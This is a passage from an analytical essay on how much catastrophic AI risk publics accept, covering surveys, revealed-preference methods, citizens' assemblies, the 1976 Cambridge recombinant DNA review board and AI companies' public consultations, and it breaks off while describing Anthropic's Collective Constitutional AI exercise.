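These answers are hard to reconcile. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk would accept it, then at least 44% of respondents expected aviation-level safety and would also accept that risk (94 + 50 − 100 = 44). Noetel puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a 1% chance of one would mean 8 million expected deaths, as many as aviation would cause in about 53,000 years. People can sensibly accept more danger for a greater benefit, so these respondents weren't necessarily confused, but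 no single number describes their tolerance.

### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel claims that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard Australians expect, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. The article cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 but doesn't show the calculation behind these multiples. The forecasts match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, including a 0.38% chance of extinction.

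With a population of 8 billion and a period of 75 years, these figures come very close to Noetel's:

1. Catastrophe short of extinction: (2.13% − 0.38%) × 800 million = 14 million expected deaths.
2. Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million expected deaths.
3. Yearly average: 44.4 million ÷ 75 = 592,000 deaths.
4. Comparison with aviation: 592,000 ÷ 150 = about 3,950.

The AI specialists in the tournament gave probabilities of 12% and 3%, and the same steps produce a ratio of about 28,000. Noetel probably did a very similar calculation.

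The 592,000 deaths a year are an average over possible futures. Aviation kills people nearly every year, whereas the same forecasters saw about a 98% chance that AI would cause no catastrophe before 2100. Noetel compares the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day. Regulators would ground the planes after the first day, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. People who especially dread large disasters could therefore find the comparison too mild. Spreading the risk evenly over 75 years is also arbitrary. If all of it fell in the next ten years, the average would be 4.4 million deaths a year, about 30,000 times aviation's toll.

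A bigger problem is that the unit of risk is unclear. Respondents endorsed aviation's safety standards, and Noetel converted these into 150 deaths a year. The article also gives aviation's risk as 1 in 30 million per flight. Applying that rate to each use of AI, or to each person, would permit a very different number of deaths. The table compares these interpretations with the upper limit that the British regulator HSE sets for people living near a nuclear plant. Its figure of 3 billion uses of AI a day is an assumption for illustration.

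| Standard for AI | Deaths allowed worldwide per year | Forecast of 592,000 deaths as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Same total deaths as aviation | 150 | 3,950 |
| Same risk to each person as two flights a year | 533 | 1,110 |
| Same risk per use as one flight | 36,500 | 16 |
| HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 800,000 | 0.7 |

Every row uses the same forecast. The forecast risk would be just tolerable under the British limit, provided that developers had also reduced it as far as reasonably practicable.

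A simpler comparison avoids most of these difficulties. Half the respondents refused a 1% risk even for enormous benefits, and the lowest forecast Noetel cites is 2%. This supports Noetel's view that AI carries more risk than much of the public would accept, if respondents and forecasters had a similar catastrophe in mind, which they may not have. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, while the tournament's definition required 800 times as many deaths.

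### Surveys in other countries

Surveys elsewhere rarely put a number on acceptable catastrophic risk. American pollsters tend to ask whether AI should have to meet a condition first. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, presents an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause until the technology "is proven to be safe". In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

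Taken literally, proof of safety means zero risk, which no aircraft or medicine achieves. Some respondents may have wanted zero risk, while others may have wanted only reasonable confidence among experts. The questions also don't show whether a person would accept a 1-in-a-million risk or a 1-in-100 risk.

Researchers have asked more directly about smaller harms. In a study covered by Insurance Journal (2018), they asked how safe driverless vehicles must be to be accepted, and the answer was about four to five times as safe as human drivers. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), researchers asked people whether they would accept the risks of using generative AI for legal tasks, in a scenario that respondents rated as medium in severity. A transport regulator can use a figure like the one for cars because crashes are common enough to provide a baseline, but there is no such baseline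 for extinction.

Polls that measure worry don't show how much risk people would accept. In October 2025, Roy Morgan asked 1,413 Australians whether AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades, and 25% said yes. Someone who said yes could put the chance at 50% or at 0.1%, and could find either figure acceptable or not. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The other voters may tolerate the risk, but they may equally doubt that politicians can reduce it, or may have given the pollster an answer they don't act on.

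### Why the answers shift

Framing, sampling and timing strongly affect the results of polls about AI, according to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*. The alternatives offered also matter. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, but 38% did when the alternative included safety rules. In Australia, the Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that a balanced approach to regulation was the most popular option, but 69% of respondents chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal rules.

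These people may not have changed their minds, since they picked the best option available each time. A survey about risk levels has the same weakness, because the options a pollster offers can determine which number looks popular. Someone who prefers 0.5% to 5% may also prefer 0.05% to 0.5%.

Small probabilities make these answers harder to interpret. Suppose the Queensland researchers had asked a second group about a ten-year delay that cut the risk from 0.05% to 0.005%. That delay would prevent only a hundredth as many expected deaths, but both delays cut the risk tenfold and might sound equally attractive. If 80% also supported the second delay, respondents would probably be reacting to the idea of more safety rather than the numbers. There is some evidence that people judge AI this way. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German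 survey in which people's estimates of how likely a scenario was had little or no correlation with how risky they rated it.

People also start from very different beliefs about the current risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median audience member at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction at about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in an earlier survey. The audience had chosen to attend, and the two surveys differed in wording and answer format. Still, someone who believes the current risk is 50% would see 1% as a great improvement, while someone who believes it is one in a million would see 1% as an alarming increase.

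Questions about delay can also leave out what people would give up. Suppose, hypothetically, that advanced AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that delaying it would cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people from 5% to 0.5%. The delay would prevent 36 million expected deaths from catastrophe. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile by this measure, because 10 million people would die without the better medicine, but a 50-year delay would not, because 50 million would die. A respondent who saw these figures might support the shorter delay and reject the longer one.

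Pollsters can reduce these problems by giving different groups different versions of a question and by stating the trade-offs. People might also give more stable answers if they had time to hear and discuss evidence, which is one argument for citizens' assemblies.

### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr inferred what risks people accept from their behaviour instead of asking them. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*, as opposed to the *stated preferences* that surveys collect. Starr assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between the dangers and benefits of familiar technologies through trial and error. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as hunting, skiing, driving and flying, and compared them with the benefit per person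 in dollars.

Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. The acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. Starr suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, which is about one in a million per hour and close to the risk of several voluntary sports.

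A rough application to AI would start from a thousandth of the disease rate, because the risk is involuntary. That gives each person a one-in-a-billion risk of death per hour. With 8 billion people exposed all year, this limit would allow about 70,000 deaths a year, more than 450 times as many as Noetel's aviation standard allows. If the cube rule held, a company that convinced a regulator its models were ten times more beneficial could claim a limit 1,000 times looser.

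Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues criticised this approach in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People often put up with dangers they don't know about or cannot afford to avoid. A family living beside a chemical plant may be unable to afford another house, so its staying there does not show that it considers the danger fair. Using past behaviour as a standard would carry such unfairness into future decisions and assume that people want the same balance of risk and benefit as they did decades ago.

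Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options, with their costs, benefits and risks, rather than a level of risk in isolation. People may accept a danger when the alternative is worse but reject the same danger when a cheap fix exists. This is a serious objection to Starr's search for a general rule, and it applies equally to a survey that asks about a probability without describing the alternatives.

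Behaviour is even weaker evidence that people accept catastrophic AI risk than that they accept the risks of skiing. Giving up chatbots would not remove the danger, so continuing to use them does not show that people accept it. Experience may also change how people feel about a risk, but nobody can safely gain experience of a catastrophe. In Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), most Americans said they would be unlikely to ride in a self-driving car, but people worried less where such cars already operated. Familiarity may have corrected an exaggerated fear, or people may have got used to a risk they would never have agreed to.

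### What a poll can authorise

A poll can undermine a false claim of public consent. If a developer ran a 2% risk of catastrophe and claimed that people accepted it in return for better medicine, the Queensland results would be good evidence against that claim, but they would not entitle anyone to run a 0.5% risk.

Survey respondents answer questions that someone else wrote, and they usually don't expect anyone to treat their answers as a decision. In a binding referendum, campaigners argue in public and every eligible voter can take part. The law fixes the effect of the vote beforehand, so voters know they are making a decision, though they may still be badly informed.

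Someone must also choose how to turn many answers into one limit. If half of a population would refuse a 1% risk, a 1% limit would match the median answer but expose that half to a risk they find unacceptable. A limit that 90% could accept might be far lower, and might deprive those willing to take more risk of benefits they badly want. Everyone has to live with the same level of global risk, so the choice between these rules is political, and survey data don't give the pollster the right to make it. A national sample also leaves out most of the people at risk. Australians, for example, cannot vote on the rules for American developers. A poll may be one of the few ways they can object, but it gives them no control over those rules.

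Respondents do have views on who should be in charge. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. The American voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62% to 24%, though the AI Policy Institute did not offer them an independent body as a third choice. Anyone who treated polls as a source of authority would have to take this preference for governments over companies seriously. Americans may also see the choice of a risk level as more technical than it is. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), they wanted policy debates to focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values.

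A regulator or an assembly could still learn a good deal from surveys, especially if it asked about several risk levels, stated the trade-offs, and gave more weight to answers that changed little when the questions were reworded. Support for federal oversight was fairly stable, ranging from 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's eight wordings. No one has shown that people's numerical tolerance for catastrophic risk is as stable. A body that set a much looser limit than respondents seemed to want should explain why to the public, but it would not be overruling a public decision.

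## Could a citizens' assembly choose the level?

A citizens' assembly is a small group of residents chosen by lot to match the population. Unlike poll respondents, they have several days to think about a question, cross-examine experts and argue with one another. Governments and parliaments have convened assemblies on abortion in Ireland and on climate policy in Britain and France, and several organisers have recently tried the method on AI.

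### How an assembly works

The sponsor, usually a public authority, first writes the question and sets the budget and timetable. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for public bodies and campaigners, starts with these choices. They affect the rest of the process. For example, an assembly asked how schools should use AI is unlikely to set a limit on catastrophic risk.

An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland shows the remaining steps. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the federal statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Each person was sent a letter with a questionnaire, and 734 answered. Of these, 177 (about 2.5% of the people invited) were willing to attend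 all four days.

A simple draw from the volunteers would have over-represented graduates, because 49% of volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44% of those who answered the questionnaire. The organisers therefore used a weighted draw, which gives people from under-represented groups a better chance. They also balanced the group by age, sex and political position. Graduates got 15 of the 40 places. If the organisers had weighted on education alone, they would have needed to give each of the 87 graduates a 17% chance of selection and each of the other 90 volunteers a 28% chance to get the same result.

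Weighting, like the quotas in an online poll, does not account for traits that nobody measures, and people who give up two weekends to discuss AI may be unusually interested in or worried about it. The organisers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly dealt with a similar problem by also balancing the group on attitudes to climate change.

The members are then briefed. On the first day in Lausanne, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works and what it takes to build, and two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation. The second day included more talks and questions. Members then deliberated in small groups with facilitators. They sorted their concerns into eight clusters, cut these to five on the third day and wrote objectives for each. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them together, voted where they had to choose, and watched the final wording being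 written on a large screen.

The last step is the sponsor's reply, in which a public authority normally explains which recommendations it will follow and why it rejects the others. EPFL doesn't make AI policy, and offered the results only as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political discussion.

EPFL was also an interested party. It helped pay for the assembly, one of its professors gave the main briefing, and one of the proposals was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as a possible recipient. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may have been right, but they could not easily have known if relevant evidence had been left out. An assembly on catastrophic risk would be easier to trust if people who disagree about the danger chose the speakers together.

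### What recent AI assemblies decided

The Swiss members produced 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. They want a federal AI office, a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. In the questionnaire beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet none of the five issues is about catastrophe. The members came closest with a general call to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. The organisers hadn't asked for a risk level, and the members, who were free to choose their own topics, mostly chose work, education and fraud.

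A citizens' assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, took up the narrower question of how local government should use AI. Its 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county can act on such recommendations, but they don't address the danger from frontier models.

The campaign group Project Save the World came closer to addressing severe risk with its "AI Risk Inquiry". In Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence*, a participant calls for measures to prevent disaster before superintelligence arrives. After five weeks, the group agreed on its recommendations by consensus. Peace Magazine published them in *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), and the first would stop data centres from depriving communities and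 ecosystems of water and energy.

Organisers sometimes use "assembly" for a different kind of event. In March 2026, the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Stakeholders bring useful knowledge but also their employers' interests, and a day leaves little time to learn an unfamiliar subject. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists recommendations on skills, computing infrastructure and health data, but none on how much catastrophic risk to accept. The participants did ask the British government to create a permanent, randomly selected citizens' assembly on AI.

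### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The closest precedent for lay people judging a potentially catastrophic technology dates from 1976. Biologists had learned to insert DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss under what conditions the work should continue. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research, issued guidelines that ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4.

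When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a quarrel among its biologists became a matter for the city, as Scheffler (2025) describes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Harvard had advertised a public meeting about the building in a local newspaper's classified pages, without mentioning recombinant DNA. A Boston weekly then ran a cover story about biohazards at Harvard, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with the university, called hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that the city council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also decided to set up a review board.

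The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the members himself rather than by lot, and explained his reasons in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists. Disagreement among scientists had raised the issue in the first place, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. His choices included a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who later became chair. None of them had experience of biology research, according to Cambridge Day.

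Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could request laboratory plans, obtain reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, and hire scientific consultants with his approval. Members met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings like a jury trial. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

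The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. The most important was to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory in every P3 experiment. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought that a P3 laboratory and the weakened strain together would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. In Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, Hayes replies that the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories, and that the weakened strain added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher". Hayes was weighing a modest gain in safety against a small inconvenience, which took common sense more than training in biology. Meselson and George Wald, a prominent opponent of the research, both praised the board's work.

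The council made the advice law on 7 February 1977. Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost, then joined the other councillors in a 9–0 vote but left an affidavit recording his objections. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses. It prohibited experiments too hazardous to run even in a P3 laboratory with the weakened strain, and created a permanent committee to oversee the research. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

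Scheffler quotes the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, who complained to MIT's provost that the city's rules forbade work the NIH allowed. The city's health commissioner suggested that if safe enough organisms didn't exist, biologists had a reason to create them. A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed the 1977 rules, and by 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to function. The city revised and restored the rules in 1981, after Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked to open a laboratory. Biogen accepted strict rules because they were predictable, whereas neighbouring towns might still ban the work after the company had built there.

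The board is good evidence that lay people can reach a sensible judgement about a dangerous technology when they have enough time and the experts disagree. But it chose safeguards, most of them taken from scientists who had studied the problem before, rather than a probability. Its authority came from an elected council with legal powers over public health, which had asked for the advice and then voted on it. Residents who disliked the outcome could vote against the councillors.

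### Which decisions suit an assembly

Assemblies are best suited to AI governance tasks that depend on moral judgement and can wait a few months. They can deliberate about values, including how much danger a society should bear and for what purpose. They can also look back at an episode and judge whether a company or regulator kept to the standards the public had been promised.

Finding out what went wrong inside an AI system, by contrast, takes specialists, quick access to internal records, and sometimes information that would help an attacker. An emergency leaves even less time. OpenAI needed 25 days just to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. The Cambridge board needed four months, and organisers need further months to recruit a new assembly. Members could still decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, such as when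 to order a developer to shut down a model, and review afterwards how officials used that power.

This division is less clear in practice. Someone who chooses between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-a-million risk has to understand how the estimates were made and how wrong they might be. If members hear from only one forecaster, that forecaster could largely determine the result. The Cambridge board handled this by hearing scientists from both sides, but they mostly argued about physical objects such as air filters, drains and bacteria. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend on models that nobody has built yet, so members would have less to inspect.

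### Why should anyone else accept the result?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that even if an assembly handles all of this well, other people have no obligation to accept its conclusions. They didn't choose the members and cannot vote them out. Supporters say that the members resemble the public, but deliberation is meant to change members' minds, and the more it does, the less they resemble a public that hasn't deliberated. Outsiders also cannot know whether they would have ended up with the majority or the minority. Asking them to accept the result anyway is asking for what Lafont calls blind deference.

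This is a serious problem for a limit on AI risk. If a 40-person assembly voted 24 to 16 to accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, someone outside it who finds that reckless would learn that 24 strangers disagree with her. Lafont would rather use assemblies to challenge governments and start public debates, which leaves the decision with the wider public.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, a leading advocate of assemblies, denies that representation requires elections. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that a lottery is democratic because everyone has the same chance of serving, while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. She accepts that equal chances alone don't give an assembly the right to bind anyone. The wider public has to authorise the arrangement, for instance by voting to create it. Citizens already live under laws made by politicians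 they voted against, and a public that had approved a lottery could accept its results on similar terms. This argument is convincing for an assembly with a legal mandate, but it doesn't apply to one that a university or charity has convened on its own initiative.

James Fishkin of Stanford University, who invented deliberative polling, makes a more modest claim. His organisers survey a random sample, let it hear evidence and discuss it in small groups, then survey it again. Fishkin argues that the second survey shows what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity. He thinks this gives other people and their representatives a reason to take the result seriously, but he doesn't conclude that they must obey it. Mongolia has used the method this way since 2017, when it began requiring a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution.

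Fishkin's claim depends on the sample. If the population would split evenly after deliberating, an assembly of 40 has about a 13% chance of producing at least 24 votes for one particular side. Even if everyone invited agrees to come, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points with 40 members and 3 with 1,000. This is one reason deliberative polls usually involve several hundred people. Organisers could also run several assemblies on the same question. If one accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in a million, the difference would probably come from the speakers or the personalities in the room, and neither number would be much evidence of what the public would think after deliberating.

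Despite these replies, Lafont's objection still holds when an assembly has the last word, but it is much weaker when an accountable body decides. An Irish assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, but nobody had to defer to it because every voter could take part in the 2018 referendum, in which 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban.

### When the sponsor backs away

An advisory assembly depends on its sponsor, as the members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate discovered. President Emmanuel Macron set it up in 2019 after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a fuel tax. Its 150 randomly selected members had to propose ways to cut French emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation.

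The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted 146 and rejected a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. The government and parliament then weakened many of those he had accepted. For instance, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever the train took under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the cut-off at two and a half. A planned referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament couldn't agree on the wording. When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average.

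Parliament was entitled to disagree with 150 unelected people. Macron's mistake was promising what only parliament could deliver, and the assembly's members had no remedy when he didn't keep his word. What happened to the flights rule could also happen to a risk level. A sponsor could adopt the assembly's limit in principle, then multiply it by ten or change what it applies to, and still say it had listened to the public. To make this harder, the sponsor could promise beforehand to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, give reasons for any change in a number, and let the members respond in public. Ireland's government had to reply to its assembly's reports in parliament.

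The government also set the convention's target. Members chose how to cut emissions and how to share the burden, but nobody asked them how much climate change to tolerate. Britain's climate assembly likewise discussed how to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, a goal already fixed in law. An assembly that set the acceptable risk of an AI catastrophe would therefore have a bigger job than either of these well-funded national assemblies had.

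### One country's lottery, everyone's risk

Even a binding national assembly would, like a national poll, leave out most of the people in danger. If an American assembly allowed American developers a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe, and a Swiss assembly chose one in a million, the Swiss would live with a risk at least a hundred times higher than they had chosen. Cambridge had a small version of this problem. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why people were talking only about Cambridge when an escaped organism could affect the whole world. In Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, the councillor Barbara Ackermann warns that scientists who cannot work in Cambridge laboratories will do the research "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

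The obvious response is a global assembly, which Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, suggested in Fortune (2023) to run alongside local assemblies. Their model was the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with national panels and a multilingual website that drew 5 million visitors. Organisers have since gained some experience of running assemblies across borders. A global assembly on climate and food security had completed its international sessions by March 2026, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026).

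The proposals differ in how much power they would give to ordinary people:

- One Project's *Democratic AI to serve the public* calls for a new international institution, the Global AI Assembly, in which people chosen by lot would define safety standards.
- Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched in 2026, wants to connect community assemblies and global deliberation to international negotiations. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance will otherwise lack legitimacy and may provoke a public backlash.
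- Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a cheaper option, in which an expert group pays existing assemblies to take on AI questions. A standing climate assembly might consider AI's environmental effects, for example.

Landemore sets out the most detailed plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would prefer years of meetings in person but doubts there is time, so she proposes three stages. First, AI models would interview huge numbers of people through AI companies' own chatbots and draft a statement of what the public wants from AI and what AI should never be allowed to do. Participants would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed into a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

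She concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users don't represent humanity and the models that summarise their views have skewed values. She defends it by comparing it to early democratic constitutions, most of which men wrote without women and later generations corrected rather than discarded. The comparison is weaker for catastrophic risk, because people might not get the chance to correct a risk limit that turned out to be too loose. She expects the final document to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments damage their reputations by violating.

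Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a limit without legal force might hold back developers who are racing one another, because the race resembles what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, while a hunter who expects the others to leave does better to chase a hare alone. In their view, the United States and China would both prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but neither trusts the other to slow down. Outside evaluators could verify what each developer does. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators engaged by the developers, using thresholds the developers wrote, could reassure a rival government, so they want a witness that all sides find credible.

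Whether an assembly could help depends on how each country values racing alone compared with both slowing down, as some invented payoffs show. Suppose each country gets 4 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it slows down alone. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better once *p* exceeds two-thirds, so an assembly that made both sides more confident could change their decisions. But if racing alone is worth 5, because the winner gains lasting dominance, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is higher than 4*p* even if the rival is certain to slow down. The assembly's reassurance would then make no difference without penalties for racing. Nobody knows which set of payoffs is closer to what Washington and Beijing believe.

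Choosing the members would also be difficult. If organisers allotted 1,000 seats by population, about 40 would go to Americans and about 170 to people in China. American politicians might refuse to let such a body restrain American companies. Organisers would also struggle to know whether members from authoritarian countries could speak freely. Giving extra seats to countries with frontier developers would make their governments more likely to cooperate, but it would favour the people who stand to gain most from the risk.

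### What an assembly on catastrophic risk would have to decide

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and the freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. An assembly could make it in his place, but it would need a much more exact question. One version might be:

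*Counting all developers together, what is the highest chance per year that AI contributes to an event killing at least a million people that the public should accept, given the benefits, and what should happen if the estimated risk is higher?*

Members would need evidence on several matters before they could answer:

1. Estimates of the current risk from forecasters who disagree, with their reasons.
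2. What people would lose from delay, such as medical treatments that arrive later, and who would bear the loss.
3. What each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes.
4. What rival companies and countries would probably do if developers covered by the limit slowed down.
5. How other industries limit the risk of large accidents, and how well those limits have worked.

Some of this evidence is secret, either for commercial reasons or because it could help someone build a weapon. Members can decide how much risk to accept without seeing details such as a recipe for a pathogen, but they need to trust whoever has seen the underlying tests. The organisers could let each camp of experts nominate a few people to inspect the confidential material and report where they agree.

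Tiny probabilities are hard to picture, so members might do better to choose between policies and let analysts work out what the choices imply. Suppose experts offer a one-year delay that would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, and most members accept. The experts then offer a second year that would cut it from 0.5% to 0.4%, and most refuse. The members have shown that they would give up a year of AI's benefits to cut the risk by half a percentage point, but not by a tenth of a point. A regulator could still use that answer if the estimates changed. If the second year turned out to cut the risk by 0.6 points, the members' reasoning would favour the longer delay, provided their view of the benefits stayed the same.

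The voting rule also needs to be settled in advance, because it can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 members want a risk limit of one in a million, 40 want one in 10,000, and any decision requires a two-thirds majority. Neither side has enough votes, so whatever rule applied before the assembly met stays in force. If that rule allows development until the assembly stops it, the 40 get more risk than even they wanted. If it requires the assembly's permission first, the same 40 can block frontier development.

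## What have AI companies' public consultations changed?

AI companies have so far consulted the public mainly through online exercises, which are faster and cheaper than a citizens' assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, helped run several. In February 2023 its founders, former Microsoft employee Divya Siddarth and former DeepMind engineer Saffron Huang, launched a programme of *alignment assemblies*, which feed public input into decisions about AI. In the two that involved AI companies, people voted on short statements online instead of deliberating together for days. On its page *Alignment Assemblies*, the Project complains that a small share of the people affected now decide, among other things, "what constitutes appropriate risk".

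### Ranking risks for OpenAI

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the national population by age, gender, income and region (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). A website called AllOurIdeas showed them two statements at a time and asked which they preferred. Each statement was meant to describe something they wanted to ensure when making AI safe for the public, and participants could add their own. The website gave each statement a priority score based on its wins and losses, so one that won about as often as it lost would score around 50.

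The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and not rely too heavily on something they don't understand. Sufficient regulation came second with 66, and a call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild" came last with 20. When the Project sorted the statements into categories, oversight, public understanding and governance scored higher on average than any particular danger. Among the eleven kinds of danger, misuse ranked first and "advanced AI", which included systems taking over, ranked third.

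A ranking of dangers, like a poll that measures worry, doesn't show how much risk anyone would accept. Wording also makes the results harder to interpret. A statement that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored only 35, the third-lowest result, although participants otherwise favoured regulation. They may have thought it went too far, or passed over it because it didn't fit the sentence they were completing.

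The Project wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five, so the organisers' suggestions didn't dictate the result. But the organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That was a reasonable way to keep a survey about safety tests on topic. In a consultation about catastrophic risk, the same rule would leave out people who think no risk is acceptable.

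OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", meaning it promised to attend a roundtable, consider the findings and respond to them. Six participants joined the roundtable. Both the Project and OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* publicly described a more ambitious exercise, saying the results would inform model evaluations and release criteria. Informing release criteria would have brought the public close to choosing a risk level.

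In its published reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, pointed to work it was already doing and said it supported research in line with the recommendations. It didn't commit to a new release rule or a deadline. Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, noted that the reply lacked specific steps. OpenAI had promised only to listen and answer, so it technically kept its promise.

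### A public constitution for Claude

Anthropic gave the public a more direct way to influence a model. It trains its Claude models partly through *Constitutional AI*, in which developers write a list of principles and an AI model judges which of two answers follows a principle better. Those judgements help train the chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that its employees had an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's values because they had written the list. In 2023, Anthropic and the Project therefore invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

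The participants used Polis, a platform on which people vote on one another's statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers first supplied 21 examples and kept 275 statements after moderation. Polis then sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted.

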